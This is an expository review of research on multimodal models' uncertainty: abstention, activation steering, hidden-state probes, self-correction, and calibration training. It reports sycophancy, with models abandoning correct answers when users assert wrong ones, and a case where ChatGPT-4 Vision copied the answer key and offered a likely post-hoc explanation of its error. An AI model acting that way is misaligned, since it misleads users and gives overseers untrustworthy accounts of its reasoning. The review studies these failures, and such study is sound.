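Activation steering tests this by changing the hidden states while the model works. Pramono and colleagues took the average hidden state for unanswerable items, subtracted the average for answerable ones, and scaled the difference to length 1. They then added this direction v to the hidden states at one layer, at every token, with strength α:

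h′ = h + αv.

In the two-number example, v is (1, 0). Adding v with a strength of 2 moves an answerable item from (1, 3) to (3, 3), closer to the unanswerable average. Subtracting v from an unanswerable item moves it toward the answerable average.

When Qwen3-VL-8B was allowed to abstain, adding the direction at a strength of 10 raised its abstention on answerable videos from 11% to 54%. Subtracting the direction at the same strength lowered abstention on unanswerable items from 67% to 32%. These figures are averages over eight combinations in which the direction came from one set of pairs and the test items from another. The next table shows how often the model abstained on answerable videos after steering. Asterisks mark two tests in which the direction and the test items came from the same set, which the researchers scored by keywords.

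| Source of the direction | Unpredictable scenes (18% unsteered) | Wall scenes (0% unsteered) |
|---|---|---|
| Walls | 90% | 46%* |
| Unobservable details | 100% | 48% |
| Videos that stop early | 70%* | 2% |
| Nonsensical questions | 96% | 4% |

All four directions had the same length, but on the wall scenes two of them often made the model abstain and the other two had almost no effect. A disturbance of this size in an arbitrary direction is therefore not enough to make the model abstain.

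Under the ordinary prompt, the intervention had almost no effect on Qwen3-VL-8B, raising abstention on answerable videos only from 0% to 1%. The researchers interpret this to mean that the internal signal affects the output only when the prompt permits the model to abstain. But under the ordinary prompt, the same intervention raised abstention from 3% to 17% in Gemma and from 13% to 50% in LLaVA, so not all multimodal models need that permission.

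### How far steering answers the objection

Unlike probing, steering shows that this direction can influence whether a model abstains. It does not show that the model relies on the direction without intervention, although subtracting the direction reduces ordinary abstention, which suggests some reliance. A more direct test, which Pramono and colleagues leave to future work, would copy hidden states from an unanswerable video into the run on its matched answerable video.

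They also acknowledge that the direction might encode a general tendency to hedge. Adding it would then produce more "I don't know" replies whether or not the model had registered that evidence was missing. The probe results are evidence against this reading, though not decisive, because the hidden states differed even on items where the model did not hedge.

The experiment also does not show that steering can make a model abstain when it should. The researchers added the direction only on answerable items, where abstaining is a mistake, and subtracted it only on unanswerable ones. Both changes made the model's behaviour worse, which is good evidence that the direction influences abstention. But pushing every reply towards "I don't know" would also raise false abstention, and might not improve PECS.

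The percentages also depend heavily on the set-up. Without steering, and when allowed to abstain, Qwen3-VL-8B abstained on 76% of the early-stopping videos in the steering experiment but on only 8% in the corrected benchmark. The two runs differed in numerical precision, frame sampling and the wording of some questions.

Not every model appears to have a usable signal of whether a question is answerable. *Visual Dependence Does Not Imply Answerability* (2026) tested InstructBLIP, an earlier open-weight model, and found that its uncertainty, its internal representations and trained probes all poorly separated answerable from unanswerable questions. Hiding the relevant part of an image changed the model's confidence much more than hiding a random part did, so the model depended on what was in the image, but the size of that change was also nearly useless for predicting answerability.

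### Signals of accuracy and of reliance on the image

Work on text-only models suggests that an internal signal of accuracy might not reach the reply because the model represents it separately from the confidence it states. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) asked models from three families each question 50 times. They then trained probes to predict how often a model would be right, using its hidden states from before it began its answer. For Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's predictions correlated with actual accuracy at 0.80. A second probe predicted the confidence the model would state. The two probes' directions were almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity below 0.04.

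Two arbitrary directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to right angles, so this shows only that the two signals are not aligned. The result changed with the prompt. When the prompt asked only for a confidence rating, the contrast between high and low confidence was partly aligned with the contrast between high and low accuracy, with a similarity of up to 0.26. When it asked for a rating and a solution together, the similarity fell as low as −0.63. Miao and Ungar attribute the drop to interference from reasoning. But their combined prompt asked for the rating first, and they recorded the hidden states before the model had written anything, so no written reasoning could have interfered.

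Steering each stated rating towards the accuracy probe's estimate then reduced Mistral-7B's calibration error on mathematics problems from 35.1 to 3.3 points. This improvement relied on the trained probe's estimate, which a developer could report directly. The steering mainly shows that a model's stated confidence can change independently of its chance of being right.

Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, looked instead for internal signs that a model given an image was answering as it would have without one. To label each reply, they removed the image and asked the question again. They labelled the original reply mirage-like if the model gave the same answer in similar words, and not mirage-like if it objected that the image was missing. To keep probes from relying on a question's topic, they paired slightly reworded versions of the same question whose replies had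 received different labels.

Simple probes of the main hidden states in Ovis2.5-2B and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model found a real but modest signal on these pairs. They were right 57% to 75% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, while a classifier that used only the text of the replies scored 45% to 67%. Probes given the difference between the hidden states with and without the image did much better, reaching 97% in one case, but the labels were defined by a similar comparison. The researchers suspect that some mirage-like answers come from clues in the question and others from a false internal image. They did no steering, and they describe their evidence as correlational.

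### Misreadings that leave no trace

The unanswerable videos all lacked the necessary evidence, whereas a model that misreads a diagram has the evidence and gets it wrong. Permission to abstain did little to reduce this second kind of error. Gemini 3.1 Pro with a low reasoning budget answered roughly 26% of the *answerable* items wrongly under the ordinary prompt, and about 24% wrongly when told that it could reply "I don't know". The answerable dice questions in the earlier evaluation were an extreme case. Models named the correct colour on top only 25.5% of the time, not far above the 16.7% expected from guessing, but abstained on just 1.8% of the questions. Pramono and colleagues trained their probes to detect missing evidence, so we can't tell from the probe results whether the hidden states contained any sign of these errors.

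Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, found a signal of doubt that was missing from stated confidence, and the point at which that signal failed. The study tested two models with about 2 billion parameters each on four-option questions about 100 food photographs, first clean and then degraded in six ways. It measured internal confidence by token probability rather than with a probe. Qwen2-VL-2B stated an average confidence of 87% to 90% in every condition, but its token probabilities were usually higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Their AUROC was 0.92 on clean images, though the model made only one error there. Four of the harsher conditions produced 7 to 13 errors each and so give better evidence, with AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.96 for token probability and 0.50 to 0.69 for stated confidence.

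In severe low light, however, Qwen2-VL-2B's accuracy fell from 99% to 22%, about chance, while its average token probability fell by only 0.06. The AUROC of token probability dropped to 0.62. The other model, SmolVLM, failed in the same way, with 42% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.54. Ferdous recommends checking image quality before an image reaches the model, since a confidence threshold applied afterwards would miss these errors.

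*The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) reports a similar blind spot without any darkening. Among the fifth of answers least sensitive to the image, 25% to 30% were both wrong and above the median in token probability. This held for most models on HallusionBench, a test that includes visual illusions.

An error that token probability doesn't reveal may still be detectable in a model's hidden states. *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues, 2026) probed these states in four open-weight models before the models began to answer questions about pictures of famous people, landmarks, plants and animals. It first tested whether each model recognised the subject of the picture, then whether the model answered correctly and, if not, whether naming the subject helped. These tests supplied labels for the probes, but they can't prove what caused an individual error.

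| What the probe had to separate | Best probe | Probability of the answer | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised from unrecognised subjects | 87 | 77 | 75 |
| Degraded images from unfamiliar subjects | 97 | 33 | 31 |
| Right from wrong answers, subject recognised | 63 | 30 | 30 |
| Facts the model lacked from facts it failed to recall | 54 | 48 | 50 |

The scores are areas under the precision-recall curve, a measure of ranking where 100 is perfect. Hidden states at the image tokens worked best for the first two tasks, and hidden states at the end of the prompt worked best for the other two. On the second and third tasks, the answer's probability did barely better than chance, while the probes did much better. So when token probabilities give a weak signal, there may still be a stronger one elsewhere in the model.

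The score of 97 is weaker evidence of unexpressed doubt than it appears, because every image in one class was artificially degraded and every image in the other was clean. The probe could have succeeded by detecting blur or noise rather than a failure to recognise the subject. A sharp drawing has no blur or noise for a probe to detect. And once a visual encoder has lost a distinction, such as that between heptagons and hexagons, neither permitting the model to abstain nor steering it can recover that distinction.

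## Does asking the model to reconsider correct the answer?

Simply asking a model to check its reading of an image again corrects few errors. Models change their answers much more readily when the user disputes an answer or suggests another, but they then give up right answers as well as wrong ones, and the change does not show that they looked at the image again.

### Four different requests

Suppose a model misreads the second bar in the earlier chart and answers 10 instead of 15. The user might reply in any of these ways:

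- "Check your answer" gives the model no new information.
- "I think you may be wrong" tells it that someone doubts the answer.
- "The official answer is 15" supplies the correction.
- "Look at the top of the second bar again" tells it where the error is.

Only "check your answer" tests whether a model can find its own mistakes. If the model corrects itself after another reply, such as "you may be wrong", the correction may come mostly from the user. A user who says this only after spotting an error has already found the mistake, and on a yes-or-no question the reply also reveals the correct answer.

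### Repaired and spoiled answers

Any request to reconsider can turn wrong answers into right ones and right answers into wrong ones. Let a be the model's initial accuracy, r the share of its errors that it repairs, and h the share of its right answers that it spoils. Then

new accuracy = a + (1 − a)r − ah.

Suppose a model's initial accuracy is a = 0.70, and that when asked to reconsider, it repairs a fraction r = 0.20 of its wrong answers and spoils a fraction h = 0.10 of its right ones. Out of 1,000 answers, it repairs 60 of the 300 wrong ones and spoils 70 of the 700 right ones, so its accuracy becomes 0.70 + 0.06 − 0.07 = 0.69. Accuracy falls even though the repair rate is twice the spoiling rate, because the model starts with more than twice as many right answers as wrong ones.

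Reconsidering raises accuracy only if r/h is greater than a/(1 − a), where a is the model's initial accuracy, r is the share of wrong answers it corrects, and h is the share of right answers it spoils. To break even, a model that starts at 70% accuracy needs an r/h ratio of about 2.3, and one that starts at 90% needs a ratio of 9. At 20%, a ratio of 0.25 is enough. A prompt that helps on a very hard test can therefore lower accuracy in everyday use, where the model is usually right.

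### A Brazilian exam and its answer key

An early study shows how easily the four requests get mixed up. *Evaluating ChatGPT-4 Vision on Brazil's National Undergraduate Computer Science Exam* (Mendonca, 2024) tested the model, which OpenAI had released in September 2023, on screenshots of each question. The model explained its reasoning step by step. Its final score was 66.3, which put it in the top tenth of candidates. The average candidate scored 36.7.

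The model's answer differed from the official key on ten of the 25 valid multiple-choice questions. Mendonca asked it to reassess each of the ten, and it switched to the official answer on four. Two or three computer scientists then independently reviewed each of the other six. They unanimously backed the key on three but disagreed about the remaining three, which some of them considered invalid. Not switching to the official answer on those last three was therefore not clearly a mistake.

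The reassessment prompt in the paper's appendix shows that the model was told its response differed from the released answer key, given the key, and asked whether it would maintain or change its answer. The model could therefore have copied the official letter without looking at the diagram again. The study also can't be used to estimate h, because nobody challenged the 15 answers that were already right.

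On one of the exam's open questions, about a truth table, the model wrongly said that a certain set of formulas could all be true together. After seeing the official answer, it wrote a revision that repeated much of that answer almost word for word, then explained that it seemed to have confused the columns. Mendonca treats this explanation as an admission, but the model had been prompted to give the concrete causes of any error, so it would probably have given a cause whether or not it was the real one.

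### Two misread diagrams

The full conversations for questions 31 and 34, both of which involved misread labels, show what happened between the first answer and the last.

Question 31 shows a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. The diagram's arrows specify what the machine writes and where it moves next. On its first step, the machine should erase a 1. The model left the 1 in place and went to the wrong state, so its account of every later step was unreliable. It chose D, but the answer key lists E.

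When shown the answer key, the model repeated the same incorrect tape contents, kept D and suggested that the key might be wrong. A person then reminded it that one statement referred to the contents without blank symbols. The model removed the blanks incorrectly, misquoted the statement so that it matched the result, and switched to E, the official answer, without having corrected the first step. It dropped E one turn later, when the person pointed out that E was inconsistent with its other conclusions, and answered that all four statements were true and no option was right.

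Question 34 asks for the estimated distances from point D in a network after two rounds of Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths. The link from D to E has length 5 and the link from D to F has length 1. The model swapped the two lengths, followed the algorithm from there, and concluded that none of the options was correct.

The model kept that answer even after receiving the answer key, which was C. It wrote that it had applied the algorithm correctly and suggested that the question might contain an error or ambiguity. It wrote that it was looking at the graph again only after a person said it seemed to have confused the lengths of the links to E and F. It then gave the link to F a length of 3, which was also wrong, and chose C anyway. When the person said this length was still wrong and suggested re-examining the image, the model changed it to 1 and chose C again.

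Even the model's final working does not support C. It gives a distance of 5 to E, while option C gives 4, and its full list of distances matches none of the five options. If C is right, there must be a link of length 3 from F to E, which appears nowhere in the model's output. The corrected length of 1 is also weak evidence that the model reread the image, since it could have come from option C, which lists the distance to F as 1.

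Mendonca counts question 34 among the four where the model came to agree with the answer key, and concludes that the model re-evaluated the labels and identified the relevant lengths correctly. The conversation better supports the narrower conclusion that the model fixed only the part a person pointed out. It didn't correct the misreading when told that its answer was wrong, or even when given the right answer.

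### A plain request to double-check

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) give the clearest figures on unaided self-correction in *Vision Language Models are Biased*. They altered pictures of familiar things, such as by giving a dog a fifth leg or an Adidas-style logo a fourth stripe, and asked five models neutral questions such as how many legs the animal had. The models answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. They answered an average of 17% correctly on the altered pictures, and about three quarters of the time they gave the answer that fit the unaltered version.

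In a second turn, the researchers asked each model to double-check its answer and give a final one. They did not say that the first was wrong.

| Model | First answer | After double-checking |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.0% | 20.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 16.6% | 20.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 13.9% | 16.0% |
| o3 | 18.5% | 21.0% |
| o4-mini | 20.3% | 20.6% |
| Average | 17.1% | 19.8% |

Every model improved slightly when asked to double-check its answer. The average gain means that double-checking corrected 3.3% of the errors if it made no right answers wrong, or 5.3% if it made one right answer in ten wrong. Telling the models in the original question to rely only on what was visible raised average accuracy by 1.9 points, so most of the benefit was available without a second turn.

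This test was unusually favourable to reconsidering because the models had so few right answers to change to wrong ones. On the unaltered pictures, the models were always right, so reconsidering could have lowered accuracy but not raised it.

Asking repeatedly would not have helped much more. When Vo and colleagues ran o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 3.7 five times on each question, at least one of the five answers was right on only 30% and 23% of the questions, respectively. Giving o4-mini tools to crop and enlarge the image raised its accuracy by only 1.9 points, and the model used them on just 30% of the questions.

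The visual encoder may not be the cause of these errors. The researchers trained a simple classifier on the encoder's vectors in a small version of LLaVA-OneVision, and it distinguished four-legged from five-legged animals 95% of the time. The complete model was right only half the time and almost always answered "four". The heptagons were different, because the encoder itself barely distinguished them from similar shapes. The classifier might have partly relied on traces of the editing that added the fifth leg, but it did just as well on plain drawings of four or five rectangles. A model may receive the information it needs and still repeat the familiar answer when asked to check.

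Removing the background raised average accuracy from 17% to 38%, a far larger gain than asking the model again produced. But it changes the model's input, and someone first has to know which part of the picture matters.

A hint can also change an answer without making it right. In another experiment, the researchers showed models two labelled examples, one animal with the normal number of legs and one with an unusual number, and hinted that the animal they were asked about had an unusual number. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 10% to 61%. The share of o4-mini's answers that gave the normal number fell from 97% to 13%, but its accuracy rose only from 0.2% to 8%, because most of its new answers were also wrong.

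### Detecting errors and repairing them

To correct an answer, a model must find the error and then fix it, and finding it seems to be harder. In *VISCO*, Wu, Ding and colleagues (2024) tested the two abilities separately. They collected 1,645 answers to questions about images, each with a short chain of thought, and had people mark every step as right or wrong and explain the errors. Then 24 models each critiqued the answers. Most of the models also revised the answers, once using their own critique and once using the human one.

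The main score, called correction gain, is r − h. With human critiques, GPT-4o scored 76 points, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 74 and Gemini 1.5 Pro 78. With their own critiques, they scored 29, 26 and 25. Of the 18 general-purpose open-weight models, eight had a negative gain with their own critiques, so they spoiled a larger share of the right answers than they repaired of the wrong ones. (LLaVA-Critic-72B, which its developers had trained to write critiques, did best among the open-weight models, at 15.)

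Accuracy can fall even when the gain is positive, because the score gives equal weight to r, the share of wrong answers corrected, and h, the share of right answers spoiled. About 69% of the original answers were right, so spoiling a given share of them affects more answers than correcting the same share of the wrong ones. A gain of 29 points could mean that GPT-4o corrected 34% of the wrong answers and spoiled 5% of the right ones, which would raise accuracy to 76%. It could also mean that it corrected 59% and spoiled 30%, which would lower accuracy to about 67%.

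The human critiques also helped a great deal. In them, people told the model which steps were wrong and why, much as the person did on question 34. The high scores show that models can use good feedback, which is a different ability from detecting that they have misread a picture.

Wu and colleagues found that models were worse at judging visual claims than at judging reasoning. On a combined score for critiques, GPT-4o got 56 on reasoning tasks and 47 on perception tasks, while people got 85 and 89. Even on the reasoning tasks, misperception caused 38% of the faulty critiques the researchers examined and contributed to another 22%. Models also tended to judge too few answers incorrect. LLaVA-v1.6-34B judged only 5.7% of its inputs incorrect, although about 31% of the answers were. When models did find an error, they tended to treat later steps as wrong too, even when those steps did not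 depend on it, so a recheck could lead them to change correct work.

The researchers devised a method called LookBack to make models consult the image. It breaks each step into separate claims, turns each claim into a question, and has the model answer it from the image before writing its critique. For the claim that a toilet is behind a cat, the question is "Is the toilet directly behind the cat?" The method raised GPT-4o's correction gain from 29 to 35 and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 25 to 36.

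LookBack is still unaided correction, since it needs no outside information, but it has a clearer reason to work than a general request to check. It depends on the model reading the image better when it answers a narrow question. That might correct a bar height the model misjudged in passing. It would be less likely to help with the drone's path, because GPT-5.2 described the path as slanting in every run.

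### When the user insists on a wrong answer

Telling a model that it is wrong changes its answer much more often than asking it to check. Sycophancy is the tendency to side with the user against the evidence. In *Talked Out of the Truth* (Islam, Okuyama and colleagues, 2026), a user asserted a specific wrong answer to questions about clocks, pathology images, mathematical figures and photographs of people. The researchers kept only questions that the model had first answered correctly, so their results measure h but not r.

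The table shows how often each model switched to the user's wrong answer in a second turn, with its reasoning and first answer still in the conversation. The user simply stated the wrong answer, expressed strong conviction, or claimed authority. The last column averages the rates for these three and two other forms of pressure, a stated belief and an appeal to what other people think.

| Model | Plain statement | Conviction | Authority | Average of five |
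|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 4 | 58% | 42% | 57% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60% | 42% | 43% | 51% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 68% | 24% | 47% | 44% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 40% | 9% | 26% | 24% |
| Grok 4.2 Reasoning | 31% | 2% | 1% | 11% |

If a model started with 700 right answers out of 1,000 and someone challenged every answer in this way, changing 44% of the right answers to wrong ones would lose 308 of them. Even if the model corrected all 300 of its original wrong answers, its accuracy would fall slightly.

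The plain statement was the most effective pressure on every model except Mistral Small 4. GPT-5.4 Mini gave way to it almost three times as often as to an expression of conviction, which is hard to reconcile with Islam and colleagues' inference that the framing of the pressure matters less than its presence. The plain statement may work better because "I'm certain it's B" reads as an opinion, while "It's B" reads as a fact about the question, but the study did not test this.

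Two of the five models gave way to pressure less often when they could see their own earlier reasoning. Grok 4.2 gave way in 37% of cases when the question and the pressure came together, and in 11% when it had already answered. Mistral Small 4's rate fell only from 60% to 54%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's rose from 40% to 51%.

The researchers also took cases in which a model had abandoned a correct answer under pressure, restored the reasoning it had written without pressure, and let it answer again. On MathVision, this restored the correct answer in 79% of cases. The researchers conclude that the altered reasoning causes the wrong answer. That is plausible, and it fits the finding by Welch and colleagues that an answer becomes highly predictable once the reasoning implies it. But correct reasoning would restore the answer whether or not the model used the image again, so the experiment does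 not show that it did.

### Disagreement that names no answer

Rabby, Papon and colleagues (2026), in *Moral Sycophancy in Vision Language Models*, measured both changes from wrong answers to right ones and changes from right answers to wrong ones. They asked 13 models whether the behaviour in a picture was morally wrong, then disagreed with whatever the model said, without offering new evidence. Since there were only two options, disagreeing in effect gave the model the other answer. Moral labels are more open to dispute than the heights of bars in a chart, so the study is better evidence about how models respond to disagreement than about how well they read pictures.

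GPT-4o changed 2.5% of its judgements on one set of pictures and 8.7% on the other. InternVL3.5-38B changed 66% and 61%. Models that corrected more of their errors also tended to spoil more right answers, which is what would happen if they were giving way without telling the two apart. Suppose a model changes a share f of its answers regardless of whether they are right. With two options, r and h both equal f, and the formula becomes

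new accuracy = a + f(1 − 2a).

Accuracy then falls if the model started above 50% and rises if it started below. This may explain why disagreement lowered accuracy for every model on the first set of pictures but often raised it on the second, where most models scored below 50%. In an extreme case, Qwen2-VL-2B called all 600 pictures in the second set morally wrong once the user disagreed. The set was balanced between the two labels, so giving that answer every time would score about 50% without using the pictures.

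Telling models to reason step by step from what is visible made them much less likely to change their judgements. In the best case on the first set, the share they changed fell from 27% to 0.7%. Rabby and colleagues rightly count this as a reduction in sycophancy, but a model that changes only 0.7% of its answers can correct at most 0.7% of them. A user who wants a model to resist pressure and also correct its mistakes has to look at how often it does each.

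### Recovery from planted errors

A single phrase expressing doubt can sometimes restore a correct answer. In *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026) planted a false statement at the start of a model's chain of thought, such as one about which side of an object faces the camera, and let the model continue. In other tests, they put a misleading caption before the question. They mainly tested five open-weight reasoning models built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, using simple questions about counting and spatial position.

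False reasoning and false captions planted in the input both caused large drops in accuracy. Accuracy partly recovered when the researchers added "But I think" after the reasoning or "But I might be wrong" after the caption. This looks like self-correction, and the added phrases resemble the "wait" that often appears in the chains of reasoning models.

They then ran the reverse test, with text that pointed to the right answer. That text raised accuracy considerably, and the same phrases of doubt lowered it again. So the phrases seem to have weakened the influence of the preceding text whether it was true or false. In the formula, the phrases increased r when the text was wrong and h when it was right.

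When false reasoning was planted, models often gave the right final answer even though their written reasoning still led to a different one. The models that best resisted the planted errors were also the most inconsistent in this way. Commercial models had the same problem but were more robust. Their responses often identified the added text as misleading and occasionally included self-corrections.

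Planted errors are probably easier for a model to overcome than real ones. When Zhao and colleagues wrote the false statement, the model's own reading of the picture could still be correct and contradict it. When a model misreads the picture, its false statement agrees with its reading, so it has no correct reading to use when a word of doubt appears in the chain.

### A second model as checker

*ESC* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) is the most optimistic recent report of prompted correction. The name stands for emotional self-correction, which is somewhat misleading because the method relies heavily on a second model. After the first model answers, the second judges whether the answer needs revising. If so, the first model receives the image and question again with a short emotional message meant to make it more careful. The second model then chooses between the old and new answers.

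This arrangement could raise r while keeping h low, because the first model reconsiders only doubtful answers and the checker can reject a bad revision. But the gains on visual tests were mostly small.

| Test | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| MathVista (mathematics with figures) | 22.2% → 23.4% | 56.1% → 56.1% |
| MMMU (expert-level questions) | 34.7% → 34.8% | 39.7% → 40.0% |
| AI2D (science diagrams) | 51.2% → 53.7% | 61.0% → 62.5% |
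| MMVP (both images in a matched pair) | 18.7% → 26.0% | 41.3% → 45.3% |

The larger gains on MMVP, which tests fine visual distinctions, are the most encouraging result for correcting misread pictures, though some of the improvement may come from the checker's own reading of the image. Qwen2-VL-7B's score rose much more, from 51% to about 80%, on a test of whether an object is present. That rise is weak evidence about correction in general, because the model's initial scores imply that it had an obvious fault to repair: it had answered "no" to almost every question.

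Nguyen and colleagues used a test of whether models comply with harmful requests to compare their emotional messages with plain instructions to review the answer. LLaVA complied with 72% of the requests at first, about 49% after a plain instruction to review, and 31% after an emotional message. A model can do better on that test by refusing more often, without reading any picture more accurately, so the comparison doesn't show that emotional messages work better than a plain "check your answer" on diagrams.

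They used a separate checker because earlier research had found that models can often correct other models' errors but not their own. *VISCO*'s results call for caution for the same reason. Its answers came from seven models, so GPT-4o was often correcting another model's mistakes and might do worse with its own.

### Does reconsidering lower unwarranted confidence?

Even if a second look seldom corrects an answer, it would be useful if it lowered the model's confidence in its wrong ones. Researchers have tested this much less than changes in accuracy. Vo and colleagues scored their double-check prompt by accuracy alone. In a separate experiment, they used a second turn to ask for confidence in the first answer, and returning to the answer was evidently not enough to make either model report low confidence. o4-mini reported 85% on average but was right about 20% of the time, and Claude Sonnet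 3.7 reported 98% but was right about 16% of the time.

Earlier results are consistent with this. Qwen2.5-VL 72B's stated confidence barely fell when it rated its answer in a second turn, and LLaVA-1.5 rejected right and wrong answers alike when challenged directly. Nguyen and colleagues found that emotional messages made a reasoning model's chains of thought sound more cautious, rated 4.5 out of 5 compared with 3.3. They measured this on the harmful requests, where caution is different from doubt about a misread label.

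A user can still learn something from whether an answer changes. If no wrong answer among the earlier 1,000 changes to a different wrong one, 870 answers stay the same after the model reconsiders, and 630 of those are right. That is 72%, barely above the original 70%, so an unchanged answer is hardly more trustworthy than it was before. Of the 130 answers that change, the first version was right in 70 cases and the second in 60. Neither version is reliable, so a change is a good reason to look at the picture. Reconsidering can thus be a useful warning even when it lowers accuracy, provided that the user doesn't simply accept the latest answer.

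A changed answer is a useful warning only if wrong answers change more often than right ones, and there is no warning when the model repeats its misreading. When given the official answer to question 34, ChatGPT-4 Vision defended its calculation and questioned the exam. The calculation followed from the lengths it had written down, but two of them were swapped, and a student without the graph could not have known that.

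## Can training make confidence track what the model saw?

Training can bring a model's stated confidence much closer to its accuracy, and some methods teach a model to report low confidence when the image is missing. There is less evidence that training helps when the image is clear but the model misreads it, because most methods have no direct way to check what the model saw.

### Why a confident guess pays

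Suppose a model has a 25% chance of correctly answering a question about a bar chart. If training gives one point for a right answer and nothing otherwise, guessing earns 0.25 points on average and abstaining earns zero. Guessing would score higher on average even if the chance of being right were only 1%. If training also subtracted a point for each wrong answer, the same 25% guess would lose half a point on average, and answering would score higher than abstaining only if the model were more than 50% likely to be right.

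The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that honest reporting gives the best result on average. One common reward subtracts it from the point for a right answer:

reward = z − (c − z)²,

where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence. If the model's true chance of being right is p, the average reward works out to p² − (c − p)². The model's report can't change p², so the best report is c = p.

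| Stated confidence | Average reward if p = 25% | Average reward if p = 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.06 | 0.29 |
| 50% | 0.00 | 0.45 |
| 70% | −0.14 | 0.49 |
| 95% | −0.43 | 0.43 |

If abstaining counts as a wrong answer with 0% confidence, a guess with honestly stated confidence still earns slightly more than abstaining. This reward therefore encourages a model to express doubt about its guess, but gives it no reason to withhold the guess.

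Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, compared the correctness-only reward with the Brier reward on Qwen3-8B, a text-only model. Rewarding correctness alone raised its accuracy on mathematics from 59.3% to 64.2% and lowered its expected calibration error from 0.344 to 0.315. If confidence had stayed the same, the extra right answers would have lowered the error more. On general reasoning, the error rose from 0.469 to 0.515. With the Brier reward, the error was 0.145 on mathematics and 0.312 on general reasoning.

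### Low numbers that the model never tries

The Brier reward can only act on confidence levels that a model reports during training. Wang and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B and two other models reported less than 50% confidence in fewer than 5% of their responses. Reinforcement learning compares the rewards of responses that the model samples, so if a model almost never writes "30%", training can rarely reinforce that number, even when it would have earned a higher reward. The researchers prove that the strength of training's effect on each confidence level is proportional to how often the model samples it. When they trained Qwen3-8B with the Brier reward, its calibration error fell but its AUROC did not rise. The model had shifted between a few high numbers to match its average accuracy, but had not become better at giving wrong answers lower confidence than correct ones.

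Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of training on example responses before reinforcement learning begins. The model answers each question 50 times, and the researchers replace the confidence in each response with

target = 0.5 × (share of the 50 answers that are right) + 0.5 × z.

If 20 of the 50 answers are right, each right one gets a confidence target of 0.70 and each wrong one 0.20. The average over all 50 is 0.40, the true success rate. The researchers then pick equal numbers of examples for each target value, so the model trains on the whole scale. They train it on the reasoning from right responses only, which lets it learn low confidence from its mistakes without learning to repeat them.

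Starting the Brier-reward training from this point lowered the calibration error to 0.086 on mathematics and 0.182 on general reasoning. AUROC rose from 0.82 to 0.86 on mathematics and from 0.69 to 0.71 on general reasoning, and accuracy improved slightly on both. Models trained with four other reinforcement-learning methods also became better calibrated.

None of these tests included images. The targets depend on an answer key, which would matter for diagrams. If a model misread the drone's path the same way in all 50 attempts, its answers would all agree, but every target would be zero. Even after training on those targets, the model might not recognise when it was about to misread a new drawing, which is the harder problem.

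### Damaged images as a training signal

An answer key shows whether the final answer is right, but not whether the model read the image correctly. Several groups try to check this by damaging the image and measuring how the model's response changes.

Du, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Perception, Confidence and Accuracy in MLLMs*, added increasing amounts of noise to the part of an image that held the key evidence. Accuracy fell sharply, while average confidence barely changed. They measured confidence by how strongly the model's token probabilities favoured one candidate over the others, averaged over the whole response, so the result does not cover confidence percentages that a model states in its answer.

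They then trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 1,936 questions, each with a clean and a noisy image. They rewarded the model for right answers, for higher confidence on the clean image than on the noisy one, and for confidence that matched correctness. Noise lowered the model's confidence on MathVision by 0.32 before training and by 1.39 after it. Confidence scores in the paper's examples run from about 15 to 17. After training, confidence also began to fall clearly when the researchers covered part of the image, changed the viewpoint or applied a mosaic, so the model had learned something more general than a reaction to noise.

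However, calibration hardly improved. The expected calibration error on clean images fell from 64.6 to 62.2 points while accuracy rose by 3.4 points, so average confidence probably did not fall. The reward may be the cause. Its calibration term adds the model's confidence when the answer is right and subtracts it when the answer is wrong, which averages (2p − 1) × c, where p is the chance of being right and c is the confidence. A model with a 60% chance of being right maximises this by reporting complete certainty, so the term is not a proper scoring rule. The researchers also updated the model only on its responses to clean images, and it could widen the gap by becoming more confident in those responses.

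The paper's accuracy gain on MathVision, from 23.0% to 42.4%, comes mostly from a separate stage in which Gemini 2.5 Pro critiques the model's answers and votes on them. Training alone raised accuracy to 26.4%, but lowered it on open-ended questions from 24.2% to 18.5%.

Xiao and colleagues train models to report visual and reasoning confidence separately. They have no label for visual confidence, so they create one by hiding 80% of the image and measuring how much this changes the probabilities of the words in the model's description. A large change suggests that the description depends on the picture. They combine this measure with how decisively the model chose its words, and train visual confidence to follow the result.

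Across 13 tests, the method lowered Qwen3-VL-4B's average calibration error from 0.421 to 0.098. Training with the Brier reward and a single confidence score lowered it to 0.167. Asking for two scores without the new visual signal lowered it to 0.164, so splitting the score made little difference by itself. The researchers also removed the images from DynaMath, a set of mathematics problems.

| Qwen3-VL-4B | Average confidence with image | Without image |
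|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 93% | 70% |
| Brier reward, one score | 94% | 53% |
| Separate visual and reasoning scores | 83% | 22% |

The trained model's accuracy with the images was 75%, so 83% was still a little too high, but it had not become needlessly timid.

Misread images are harder to catch with this signal. GPT-5.2's description of the drone's path depended on the drawing and never varied, so it would probably have received a high visual score. When Xiao and colleagues compared the signal with Gemini 3 Pro's verdicts on 1,500 image descriptions, its AUROC was 0.746, which is useful but leaves many errors unmarked. They also rescale the signal within each training batch, which keeps the average target near 0.5 however many pictures the model reads correctly, so a visual confidence of 80% can't mean an 80% chance that the description is right. The score can still rank descriptions.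 When the researchers labelled 1,000 responses by hand, the trained model reported clearly lower visual confidence where it had misread the image, while the untrained model's visual confidence was high either way.
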